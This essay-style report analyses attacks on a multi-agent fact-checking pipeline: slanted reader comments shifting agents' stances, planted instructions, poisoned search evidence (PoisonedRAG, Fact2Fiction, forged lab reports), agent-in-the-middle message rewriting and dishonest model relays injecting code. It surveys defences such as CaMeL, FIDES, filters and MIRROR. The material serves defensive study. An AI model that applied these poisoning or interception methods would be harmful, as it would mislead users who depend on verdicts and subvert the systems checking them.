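The agents also partly corrected one another. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the incoming stance differed from the one the receiving model took on the official evidence alone. The receiver changed the incoming stance in 42% of these cases, and on average it moved about a quarter of the way back to its own view. It adopted the incoming stance 76% of the time when the sender was the same model and 53% of the time when the sender was a different one. Using different models might therefore help, although there was no clear difference between mixed and single-model chains in how much of the shift survived.

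A misinformation detector may not correct itself this well. Every agent in the experiment had the full official evidence and was asked to treat the previous opinion as reference only and form its own judgement. The plugin's manager has no evidence of its own and only reports what the verifier decides.

*Thought Virus* describes a similar pattern. In its experiments, researchers biased one agent towards a concept using text with no apparent connection to it. The bias spread through a network of six agents, growing weaker but not disappearing.

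### Why the transcripts look clean

In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, an auditor who searched the agents' written reasons for claims from the comments would have missed nearly all of the comments' influence. Only 14 of the first agents' 288 reasons (4.9%) restated such a claim. The stances that accompanied the other 274 still moved by an average of 0.147. GPT-4.1 checked the reasons and could count a claim as restated only if it found a supporting quotation.

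The comments did make the tone of the reasons more negative. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average fell from −0.032 to −0.128, and the tone became more negative in 28 of the 32 cases. An auditor couldn't spot such a small change in a single transcript, because a negative reason may just reflect negative evidence. In the Eastmere case, for example, the verifier might write that "the authority's assurances remain contested" after reading the comments. That sentence is accurate and repeats none of the comments, but they could still have influenced it.

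A more reliable test is to run the verifier with and without the comments and compare the verdicts, which is how Hsu and colleagues measured the comments' influence. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, an auditor should repeat both runs several times before attributing a difference to the comments.

The experiment measured political stance rather than judgements of truth. There is no agreed correct answer to whether voters should recall an official, so a shift in stance isn't necessarily an error. A verifier deciding whether a reservoir is poisoned can rely on test results, which may make it harder to sway. Tong and colleagues show that comments can also distort true-or-false judgements, but they used weaker models and comments written to mislead. Nobody has yet measured how such an error passes through a chain of fact-checking agents.

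### Labelling text by source

The simplest defence is to label each piece of text with its source, such as "reader comment" or "message from the crawler". Lee and Tiwari labelled agents' messages this way and found that the labels alone reduced attack success by only 5%, but worked better when combined with marks around untrusted text.

Labelling comments may do little to stop their slant from influencing agents. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, the agents' stances shifted even though a heading identified the ten comments as comments from Threads. The researchers didn't test unlabelled comments, so the heading may have reduced the effect somewhat.

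Labels are more useful when ordinary software enforces them, because then the defence doesn't depend on a language model taking notice. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system called FIDES that does this. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything an agent produces from a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. A more detailed version of the label lists everyone who could have written part of the text:

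writers(x and y together) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If the manager summarizes the Eastmere article and its comments together, the summary's label names the reporter and all thirty commenters. Software can then refuse to treat the summary as the newspaper's own statement. If it summarizes the article alone, the label names only the reporter. Neither label shows whether the summary is accurate.

### Marking untrusted text as data

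Another approach is to mark untrusted text so that the model treats it as material to examine rather than as instructions. Spotlighting, a well-known version, puts special characters around the text or encodes it.

Wen and colleagues compared this method with several others on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. In the table, an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

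| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| Spotlighting | 59.85% | 45.42% | 35.22% |
| Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 63.23% | 47.51% | 14.69% |
| PIGuard, a detector of planted instructions | 43.33% | 16.38% | 0.85% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 33.39% | 0.00% |
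| AGENTSYS | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |

Spotlighting did slightly worse than no defence. The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might follow the marks more reliably, so this is weak evidence against using them now. Marks take little effort to add, but a builder shouldn't rely on them alone. They have no obvious effect on slanted comments, because a verifier can treat a comment purely as data and still give it too much weight.

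### Separating reading from deciding

The last two systems in the table keep untrusted text away from the agent that makes the plans. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind's CaMeL does this with two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the web page, and writes a plan as a short program. The quarantined model reads the page and extracts the information the plan calls for, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

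For the Eastmere page, the plan might be to fetch the article, ask the quarantined model which claims it makes, search for evidence on each one and report the result. The planted comment couldn't add a step to this plan, such as visiting another website. But it could still cause the quarantined model to answer that the article makes no claims about the water.

This limits the design's use for fact-checking. CaMeL is meant to stop harmful actions, and a wrong answer from the quarantined model often does no harm if the rules prevent a dangerous use of it. But a misinformation detector gives its answer to the user, so a wrong answer can mislead them even if no harmful action follows. FIDES has the same gap, because by default it treats replies to the user as harmless and checks its rules only before the agent uses a tool. Costa and colleagues point out that a builder can also check replies.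 But a rule that no verdict may depend on untrusted text would block every verdict, since the detector's job is to judge untrusted pages.

The two designs work well against harmful actions. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only with its rules on. With the rules on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a stronger model. In Wen and colleagues' test, CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable. The choice of model may explain part of the gap, because CaMeL's planner has to write a working program in advance, which is hard for a small model. Wen and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system.

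Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. A developer can require certain steps to happen in a certain order, and the software rejects any plan that could break that rule. A fact-checking system, for example, might require the verifier to read the whole article before any warning goes out. This rule would catch a skipped step but not one the verifier carried out badly.

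### Passing only fixed fields

AGENTSYS, Wen and colleagues' system, also uses separate agents to read untrusted text. Before the main agent sees any of a tool's output, it lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary agent reads the output and fills in the fields, and the system then discards that agent and everything it read. Without the system's other checks, this separation reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%, but the main agent completed fewer ordinary tasks.

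The protection a field gives depends on what it can hold. A field with k possible answers carries at most log₂ k bits of information, so a yes-or-no field carries at most one bit and a choice of four at most two. That is too little to hold an instruction for the next agent, but a free-text field can hold one, and AGENTSYS allows such fields. FIDES can force the quarantined model to choose from a list, and its rules can then treat a yes-or-no answer as safer than a sentence.

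The short reply from the plugin's verifier should stop a planted instruction from spreading further, but it doesn't protect the status itself, because changing "false" to "true" takes only one bit.

Fixed fields can also leave out information the next agent needs. An attacker could put slanted wording in the free-text entry of the manager's record of qualifiers, which covers who disputes the claim and why. The table shows what a stricter record would preserve.

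| Field | Allowed answers | What an attacker could still do | What the field leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the article treats the claim | Endorses, reports, disputes, unclear | Cause the wrong choice | Hedges and emphasis |
| Whether anyone named in the article disputes it | Yes, no | Reverse the answer | Who disputes it, and why |
| Where to check | Chunk numbers | Point to the wrong passage | Nothing, if the reader opens the right chunks |
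| Why they dispute it | Free text | Add instructions or slanted wording | Nothing, if the summary is accurate |

Hsu and colleagues' results support withholding the written reason, but the researchers didn't measure how this affects accuracy. Their agents also had little need for the reason, because each had the full official evidence. A verifier that received only the first two fields would have to judge the Eastmere article without knowing about the tests.

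A sensible compromise is to give the verifier the full text but restrict what it sends back. The verifier would act as the quarantined model, with no tools and no memory of earlier pages. It would read the original article and the evidence, then return a verdict, the numbers of the chunks it relied on and the number of any matching headline in the database. Ordinary software could then look up those chunks and the headline and show them to the user without another language model rewriting them. With 5,000 stored headlines, the headline number carries about 12 bits of information. An attacker might cause the wrong headline to appear but couldn't write a new one.

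This arrangement keeps a planted instruction from spreading beyond the verifier, but the instruction can still fool the verifier. Hsu and colleagues recommend treating public comments as hostile by default when they appear beside verified sources. The verifier could therefore judge the article without its comments, then check any factual claims in the comments separately. If a builder wants to use comments as context, the detector can run the verifier with and without them and send the page to a person when the verdicts differ. These steps don't help if the slant is in the article itself, because the verifier has to read the article to judge it.

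## False evidence handed to the verifier

False material elsewhere on the web can mislead a verifier even when the page it is checking arrives intact. An attacker could leave the Eastmere article and its comments alone and publish a forged laboratory report on another site. The report would only have to look credible and turn up when the verifier searched for tests of the reservoir. It would need no hidden commands, and Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that defences built to find such commands don't work against this kind of attack.

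Aldahoul and Zaki's plugin uses a database of known falsehoods rather than a web search, so an attacker would have to tamper with that database. Verifiers that do search the web depend on the results they get.

### Splitting a claim into questions

Many recent fact-checking systems break a claim into smaller questions before they search. InFact, which won a 2024 fact-checking competition, first lists the questions that would settle the claim. For each question, it writes search queries, retrieves the five passages whose embeddings are closest to each query, and works out an answer. It then combines the answers into a verdict: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. DEFAME, a similar system, plans each new search using the results so far, instead of fixing its questions in advance.

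This makes older attacks less effective. In PoisonedRAG, the best known of them, a language model writes passages that support a false answer, worded so that a search for the question will find them. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) reports that five such passages per question fooled GPT-4 between 90% and 99% of the time in the original tests, which used ordinary question answering.

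*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why splitting a claim into questions helps, using the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A PoisonedRAG passage might say that close friends confirm the letter, but a system that splits the claim also asks who first published the story. The planted passage doesn't answer that question, so the search returns genuine evidence that the story came from Scoopertino, a satirical site about Apple, and that answer can outweigh several bad ones.

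In tests, PoisonedRAG reversed 57.4% of verdicts in a simple system that searched once for the whole claim. Splitting the claim helped, but the attack still reversed 42.4% of verdicts in DEFAME and 45.3% in InFact.

### The Fact2Fiction attack

He and colleagues then designed an attack on systems that split claims into questions. Their attacker, also built from language models, splits the claim in a similar way and chooses a false answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent. It writes passages to support each answer, with more for the questions that matter most to the verdict.

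The researchers used claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims checked by professional fact-checkers. Each claim comes with an average of 823 items of web evidence. For each system, they kept only the claims it had correctly supported or refuted before the attack, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. They then planted passages equal to between 1% and 8% of the clean evidence. An attack succeeded if the verdict changed from supported to refuted or the reverse. The table gives the success rates.

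| Planted passages | DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | InFact, PoisonedRAG | InFact, Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| 2% | 40.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% | 54.5% |
| 4% | 45.0% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

For the average claim, 1% of the pool is about eight passages. The verifier reads only part of the pool, and at 1%, the planted passages made up 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved and 25.4% of what InFact retrieved. Builders should therefore measure a verifier's exposure by the attacker's share of its search results.

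The content of the passages also matters. At a 1% poisoning rate, PoisonedRAG took up slightly more of DEFAME's search results than Fact2Fiction did, but it reversed fewer verdicts.

### How far these figures apply

Both the attacker and the fact-checking systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. When He and colleagues ran DEFAME on Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, Fact2Fiction reversed 24.4% and 25.5% of verdicts at 1%, and 46.0% and 46.6% at 8%. PoisonedRAG was only three or four points behind at 1%. The paper also gives two different figures for PoisonedRAG against DEFAME on GPT-4o mini at 1%, 33.5% and 25.2%, without explaining the difference. The size of Fact2Fiction's advantage is therefore less certain than the general danger from planted evidence.

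Using a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the passages raised the attack's success rate against DEFAME on GPT-4o mini from 42.4% to 50.9% at 1%.

The experiment also assumes that the attacker can get material into the evidence pool. The researchers inserted it directly, so they didn't test whether a search engine would find the pages and rank them highly enough. Getting pages into the search results may be the hardest step in practice, but it is possible. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

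### Should a fact-checker publish its reasons?

In Fact2Fiction, the attacker first submits the claim to the fact-checker and reads its explanation to learn which evidence decided the verdict. The attacker then knows what to contradict and where to concentrate its passages. If a verifier explained that it rejected the Eastmere rumour because of two clean tests, an attacker would know to forge a third test.

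He and colleagues measured the two uses of the explanation separately. At 1%, removing the guidance on where to concentrate lowered the success rate by 7.8 percentage points against DEFAME and 12.4 against InFact, while removing the guidance on what to contradict lowered it by only 1.5 and 2.6 points. At 8%, removing the guidance on where to concentrate lowered the rate by only about 3 or 4 points, because an attacker with that many passages can cover every question anyway. They never removed both kinds of guidance at once, so the explanation's total benefit to the attacker is unknown.

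Withholding explanations would also fail to stop attacks that never query the target system. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, in which the attacker searches the web for the evidence a fact-checker would probably find and tests false passages on their own fact-checker.

Readers would lose the reasons they need to judge whether a verdict deserves their trust, and a person wrongly accused of spreading a falsehood would lose the reasons they need to object. Published sources also help outsiders find bad evidence. In October 2026, chatbots' citations allowed reporters to discover that the chatbots were relying on an obscure election site.

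Publishing reasons therefore seems worth the risk. Limiting how many claims a user can submit would do little, since the attacker needs only one answer per claim. A more promising precaution is to save the evidence behind each published verdict. If a later check of the same claim reverses the verdict because of pages that appeared after the first check, the system could send the case to a person. It shouldn't discard those pages automatically, since they may contain genuine new evidence. Nobody has tested this precaution against Fact2Fiction.

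### Later attacks and newer models

Wu and colleagues tested their attack on 100 claims from each of four collections, covering general knowledge, science, climate and health. They planted up to five passages per claim and counted only full reversals as successes. When they planted five passages and the system retrieved ten, at least half the evidence was genuine, but the attack still succeeded 75% of the time on average across 11 models. When the system retrieved only five, the planted passages could make up all the evidence, and the average rose to 86%. In one test, planting a single passage per claim in a pool of 5.4 million reversed 58% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts.

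An agent that wrote its own queries and searched repeatedly did no better. With five planted passages per claim, the attack fooled it in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the collection. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4. They gave each system 638 claims, each with three documents, and replaced one, two or all three documents with false ones. On average, the most damaging replacements were real documents in which the attacker had changed a decisive name, number or date. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right label out of six with each of four methods.

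| Method | No false documents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: judges the claim in one step | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| SAFE: splits the claim into facts | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| RAFTS: argues both sides, then judges | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| STEEL: assesses the evidence in stages | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Splitting the claim made the results worse here. With only one false document, SAFE's performance fell much further than the direct method's, and it also did worst on a score that gives partial credit for near misses. Wang and colleagues conclude that splitting offers no general protection when the system judges each fact from contaminated evidence.

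SAFE's way of combining its answers may be partly at fault. On 355 individually labelled parts of claims, SAFE judged 48.7% correctly when given one false document, compared with 39.2% for the direct method. This is a reason for builders who split claims to test the final step separately from the answers that feed into it.

These results don't contradict He and colleagues' finding that splitting weakens PoisonedRAG. In their experiment, each question led to its own search, which could bring in honest evidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every method received the same three documents, so splitting couldn't add new evidence.

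### Apparent support from several sources

Bi and colleagues studied ten recent search agents, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They planted pages about invented brands among 72,039 real pages and asked the agents for product recommendations. Some planted pages only praised the brand. Others put the praise in a buying guide or ranking, and the most elaborate added fake certifications, test reports and customer feedback.

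When the agent saw a planted page, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the invented brand 29.7% of the time if the praise had no support and 51.6% of the time if the page added fake support. Instructions to be cautious cut these rates to 17.2% and 33.3%, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3, an open model, had the best result, recommending the brand in 11% to 24% of cases when told to be cautious.

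The cautious instructions raised the share of cases in which agents found independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. Agents found such evidence equally often with crude and elaborate pages, but they endorsed the brand more often when the pages were elaborate. Checking changed their conclusions less often when the false claim seemed well supported. The instructions also increased text processing by about a quarter and made every agent's answers slightly less useful.

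An agent asked for shopping recommendations looks for something to endorse, whereas a verifier starts with a claim to test, which may make it more sceptical. But a forged laboratory report about the Eastmere reservoir would exploit the same weakness, and the models tested on shopping advice are much closer to current ones than those in the Fact2Fiction experiment.

### The election site that chatbots relied on

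Bad evidence can reach a verifier even when there is no attacker. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *The Washington Post*) describes the Ballot Brief, a guide to US candidates run by one person, Ben Torres Ezrick. He uses AI agents to collect the information and designed the site to attract chatbots as well as human readers.

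The reporters asked chatbots from six companies to provide a voter guide for an address in each of about 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site contained many errors. It merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the error about Husted.

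The reporters didn't count how many of the chatbots' mistakes came from the Ballot Brief. But in a companion article, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), they found that wrong answers often resulted from citing inaccurate websites that also seemed to be partly AI-made.

Chua (2026), in *Where Truth Lies*, sees no malicious intent in the site and suggests that chatbots favoured it because it was well structured and cited its sources. Chatbots sometimes could not access better sources. For example, Ballotpedia, an established guide with a staff of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings.

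After the reporters shared their results with OpenAI, the share of ChatGPT answers citing the Ballot Brief dropped to 4%. Anthropic's Claude, which at first used established non-profit guides, often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. A company can quickly stop relying on one site, but that does little to keep its model from citing similar sites.

Deliberate campaigns can look much the same. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank, which an advertising firm with Israeli government funding created to steer chatbots towards pro-Israel arguments. The site published more than half a million words in nine days. A verifier can't determine a publisher's motives, so its safeguards have to work for both kinds of site.

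### Filters for planted evidence

One defense is to remove suspicious passages before the verifier reads them. He et al. tested a filter that divides the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and discards the more tightly packed group, assuming that an attacker's passages resemble one another. At a 1% poisoning rate, the filter cut Fact2Fiction's success rate from 42.4% to 26.0% against DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% against InFact. It worked better against PoisonedRAG, whose passages are more alike, cutting its success rate to 10.0% against DEFAME and 13.9% against InFact.

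Qazi and colleagues' filter, GLAD, starts from the opposite theory, that honest passages resemble one another and planted ones stand out. It retrieves 20 passages and gives each a coherence score, which is its average similarity to the other 19:

coherence(i) = [cos(i, 1) + … + cos(i, 20), leaving out cos(i, i)] / 19

GLAD combines this with a vocabulary comparison and keeps the ten least suspicious passages. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted passages and had a negligible effect on accuracy when there was no attack. However, it always discards half the passages, so discarding ten at random would remove about 50% of the planted ones.

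The experiment by Qazi and colleagues also differs from an attack on a working verifier. They planted false evidence only in a small classifier's training data, and the attacker didn't know about the filter. Planted passages never made up more than about 35% of the search results. In DEFAME they made up 65%, and at that level a filter that relies on the majority might delete the genuine evidence.

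Both theories could fail on the Eastmere rumour. If four news sites publish the water authority's statement almost word for word, the first filter may wrongly classify the copies as an attacker's passages. If most sites repeat the rumour and only one carries the denial, GLAD may discard the denial. Marking these passages is safer than deleting them, as with suspected planted instructions.

Voting can backfire too. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each passage separately and take the majority verdict, their attack's success rate rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. They suggest that an honest passage often covers only part of a claim and so leads to "not enough information", whereas each planted passage seems conclusive. Grouping similar passages before the vote reduced the success rate but didn't stop the attack.

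### What to record about each source

The attacks on DEFAME and InFact and those in *ADMIT* relied on the text of passages. Wu and colleagues note that real fact-checkers also consider the source, publisher and date, which their experiments left out. The results may therefore overstate the danger to a verifier that uses this information well, though nobody has measured by how much.

For the Eastmere rumour, the evidence handed to the verifier might look like this:

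| Passage | What it says | Origin of the information | First seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news site | Chemicals poisoned the reservoir | A resident's post | Tuesday |
| News aggregator | Chemicals poisoned the reservoir | The same post | Wednesday |
| Laboratory report | A water sample contained solvents | A laboratory with no other trace online | Wednesday, on a new site |
| Water authority | Two tests found nothing | The authority's own tests | Wednesday |

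Three passages support the rumour and one opposes it, but the three come from only two origins, one of which is a laboratory that nobody can identify. The verifier should therefore treat passages as independent only if their information comes from different places. Wang and colleagues' benchmark does part of this automatically by merging copies of a document and grouping web addresses that belong to the same publisher. That wouldn't expose an attacker who sets up several sites under different names, so for an important claim the verifier should look for the original test or document.

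Source ratings would help with the unknown laboratory, but Chua points out that someone has to decide which sites deserve trust, that new sites appear faster than they can be rated, and that ratings favour established brands. The water authority of a small town might have no rating at all. A good rating for a whole platform is also weak evidence about a post by one of its users.

Chua proposes giving an AI system a fixed list of checks instead, such as when a site began, who works for it, who links to it and how it corrects mistakes. People could then see from the results why the system trusted a source. Chua concedes that propagandists would try to game the checks. The checks should also apply to the address the passage came from, because an attacker can copy a newspaper's name and style into an edited article.

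Checking dates catches a different kind of error. Comparing the bill's date with the start of Husted's term would have exposed the Ballot Brief's mistake. The record should include the date of the event, the publication date shown on the page, and the date the crawler or a web archive first captured the page. An attacker can put any publication date on a page, but faking an old copy in someone else's archive is harder.

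### When the evidence is insufficient

A verifier that must answer "true" or "false" is easier to attack than one that can also answer "not enough evidence", because some attacks on the second will produce an undecided verdict instead of a wrong one. Under attack at 1%, DEFAME reversed 42.4% of its verdicts without the clustering filter and 26.0% with it, while the share that became undecided rose from 13.4% to 21.2%. About half of the filter's apparent benefit therefore came from verdicts that became undecided instead of staying right.

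Allowing the verifier to answer "not enough information" doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the verifier may not use that option. Wu and colleagues looked at claims that GPT-4o had answered with "not enough information" both with and without honest evidence. Their attack changed 98% of those answers to the verdict the attacker wanted, compared with 52% for claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly both times. Planted evidence does the most damage when honest evidence is scarce, as it usually is in the first hours of a news story.

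A builder could therefore require two independent origins before the verifier gives a firm verdict on a new claim. This rule would stop one forged report from settling the Eastmere question, but it would also delay a firm verdict based on the water authority's tests until someone else confirmed them. That delay might be enough for an attacker who only wants to keep a rumour alive.

When a verdict is undecided, the manager should therefore tell the user whether evidence is lacking or conflicting, as AVeriTeC does in its labels. For Eastmere, it could say that the water authority reports two clean tests and that the only contrary test comes from a laboratory it couldn't identify, which would tell a resident far more than "unverified".

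## Messages altered on the way between agents

A message can change between two agents even when both work correctly. The crawler might send "The water authority denies that chemicals from the fire reached the reservoir", and the verifier might receive the same sentence with "confirms" in place of "denies", yet the judge agent's checks would still pass.

To alter a message between agents, an intermediary must be able to read and rewrite it. The intermediary is often an ordinary commercial service. For example, a message broker holds messages from one program until another collects them. A gateway directs requests to the right server. A relay gives customers access to language models from several companies through one account. The operator of such a service, or anyone who breaks into it, could alter messages.

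### Which pipelines are exposed

| How the text travels | Who could alter it on the way |
|---|---|
| All agents run in one process on one computer | Only someone who controls that computer, and who could change the agents too |
| Agents on separate servers connect to each other directly, with encryption | Nobody, unless they break the encryption or one of the servers |
| Agents exchange messages through a broker or gateway that decrypts them | The operator of the service, or an intruder in it |
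| An agent reaches its language model through a relay | The operator of the relay, or an intruder in it |

Aldahoul and Zaki don't say where each of their plugin's agents would run. In their experiments, they ran Llama and one embedding model on their own data-centre chip and used the other two embedding models over the internet. Most readers' computers couldn't run that set-up, so a working plugin would probably run its crawler in the browser and its verifier on a server. The crawler's handoff would then cross a network, but those of the manager, verifier and judge wouldn't if all three shared one process on the server.

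The embeddings also need protection. If a relay changed a chunk's embedding, the verifier would compare the chunk with the wrong headline, but a person reading the chunk would find its text intact.

### The agent-in-the-middle attack

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker can achieve by controlling only the messages that reach one agent. The attacker knows the group's task but not which models it uses or how its agents connect. The attacker uses a language model to read each intercepted message, assess how well the previous attempt worked, and write new instructions for the victim. The victim's replies then influence the other agents.

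The researchers built groups of three to six agents with AutoGen and Camel, two toolkits for multi-agent systems, and gave them multiple-choice science questions and programming problems. In some tests, the attacker wanted a particular wrong result, such as a shifted answer letter or an extra function that scans the user's file names. In others, the attacker wanted the group to refuse the task. The table shows attack success rates for AutoGen with GPT-4o, meaning the percentage of tasks in which the group did what the attacker wanted.

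| Attacker's aim | Chain | Tree | All agents connected | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the answer to a biology question | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Add the file-scanning function to a program | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Refuse a biology question | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Refuse a programming problem | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |

On the biology questions, the chain was by far the easiest arrangement to steer towards a wrong answer. In the other arrangements, agents could discuss and challenge an answer. When all agents were connected, the attack success rate was 95.3% if the attacker intercepted messages to the third agent, compared with 43.9% for the second.

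A crawler, a manager and a verifier form a chain, but chains may not always be as vulnerable as these results suggest. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack with Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, to test a defence. On science questions, the attack succeeded 20.1% of the time against their AutoGen chain, the hardest arrangement to attack, and 89.8% of the time against their Camel chain, the easiest. A builder therefore can't infer a pipeline's resistance from its shape.

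He, Lin and colleagues also attacked two complete systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, which passes work down a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when it targeted the two agents that plan the product, but succeeded 45% to 69% of the time when it targeted the two that take part in coding. The researchers attribute ChatDev's resistance to its design, which fixes the goal and expected output of each phase. This fits the earlier evidence that narrow reply formats keep planted instructions from spreading.

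Neither study included fact-checking, where an altered answer may be harder to notice. The science questions had four options, and the attacker tried to move the answer four letters along, for example from B to F. Another agent could notice that F isn't an option, but a verdict changed from "false" to "true" would still be a valid verdict.

### Changing the question or the answer

The agent-in-the-middle attack has to persuade the victim, but someone who controls the connection can edit the verdict directly. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay that changed one field in a language model's response, the field that determines what the agent does next. On one security benchmark, this redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks while the user's own task still finished normally, compared with 42.6% for planted instructions. A better model wouldn't have helped,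 because the relay changed the response after the model had answered.

A relay can also have the model rewrite the surrounding explanation to match the altered field. The style then doesn't reveal the change, so an auditor who reads the verifier's reasons may find a fluent argument for a verdict the verifier never gave.

In *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues studied changes to the question instead. They took general-knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly, added text to each question on its way to the model, and counted how often the answer became wrong. The models had no documents to consult.

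| Text added to the question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to answer wrongly | 55.3% | 41.8% | 85.3% |
| A false statement about the subject | 42.9% | 17.2% | 30.3% |
| A statement about something else | 26.3% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

For GPT-4o, a false statement did no more harm than an irrelevant one. Some of these errors may have little to do with the attack, because the researchers chose the questions with the models set to give their most probable answer, then ran the attacks with more random settings. They report no attack-free run at those settings. The effect of the instruction is much too large to be explained by the change in settings. GPT-4o mini, the model behind the plugin's topic agent, was the most likely of the seven models to follow the instruction.

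Fastowski and colleagues also tried to detect attacks from how uncertain the model was about each word of its answer. They scored each detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a random attacked answer as more suspicious than a random untouched one. Guessing scores 50%. Detectors trained for one kind of attack averaged 87% to 95%, but a detector for all three kinds averaged 59%, so a builder who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on this signal.

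### What transport encryption protects

Most internet traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the "https" in a web address. When the crawler's message passes through a gateway that has to read it, the following happens:

1. The crawler connects to the gateway, checks its certificate and agrees on temporary secret keys with it.
2. The crawler encrypts the chunk. Anyone who intercepts it on this stretch sees only scrambled data, and the gateway will reject it if they change it.
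3. The gateway decrypts the chunk to find out where to send it, and now holds the plain text.
4. The gateway opens a second encrypted connection, to the manager, and encrypts the chunk again with different keys.
5. The manager decrypts the chunk and confirms that nobody has changed it since the gateway encrypted it.

If the gateway rewrites the water authority's denial after step 3, every check still succeeds. The gateway is a legitimate endpoint of both connections, so it can change the message without breaking the encryption. Backman, Richer and Sporny point out in *RFC 9421*, an internet standard for signing web messages, that TLS guarantees integrity only over a single connection, while the path between two programs may consist of several.

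Sending a hash along with the chunk doesn't help, because the gateway can replace the hash too.

### How often relays interfere

Some relays abuse this position. In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 relays for language models, 28 of them paid and 400 free. Nine inserted malicious code into responses, eight of them free. Seventeen used login credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. Two used triggers to avoid detection, so a few test messages may not expose a dishonest relay.

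A later test of more conventional services found no such attacks. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, examined 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They screened 3,332 responses to coding and set-up requests and confirmed no inserted content. But they found other irregularities:

- The answers of nine relays differed measurably from the official model's. Seven of the nine were among the ten that undercut the official price.
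- Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. The relay might be adding text to the request or counting differently.
- Four relays returned requests to use tools although the researchers had switched tools off. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

The results also varied over time. Of 35 combinations of relay and model that the researchers tested twice, seven gained or lost a flag for unusual answers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues stress that such differences don't prove a relay swapped the model, since changed settings or stored answers could also cause them.

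This is a more ordinary worry than sabotage for a fact-checking pipeline. A builder might measure a verifier's accuracy with one model, then use a cheap relay that runs the verifier on a different model or adds instructions. Running a fixed set of claims through both the relay and the official service every few weeks would reveal large differences. Neither study looked for changes to news text or verdicts, so nobody knows how often those occur.

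### How MIRROR works

Lun and colleagues propose a defence called MIRROR, which sends the same message over several routes, such as different companies' gateways or brokers, and accepts it only if the hashes from more than half of the routes match.

The sending agent writes its message once. Software converts it to a standard sequence of bytes, calculates the hash and sends out copies. The number of routes, k, is odd, with k = 2t + 1. The full text and its hash go over t + 1 routes, and the other t carry only the hash. With five routes, t is 2, so three carry the text and its hash and two carry only the hash.

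The receiver counts the hashes. If h is the number of routes that report the most common one, the receiver accepts the message only when

h > k / 2

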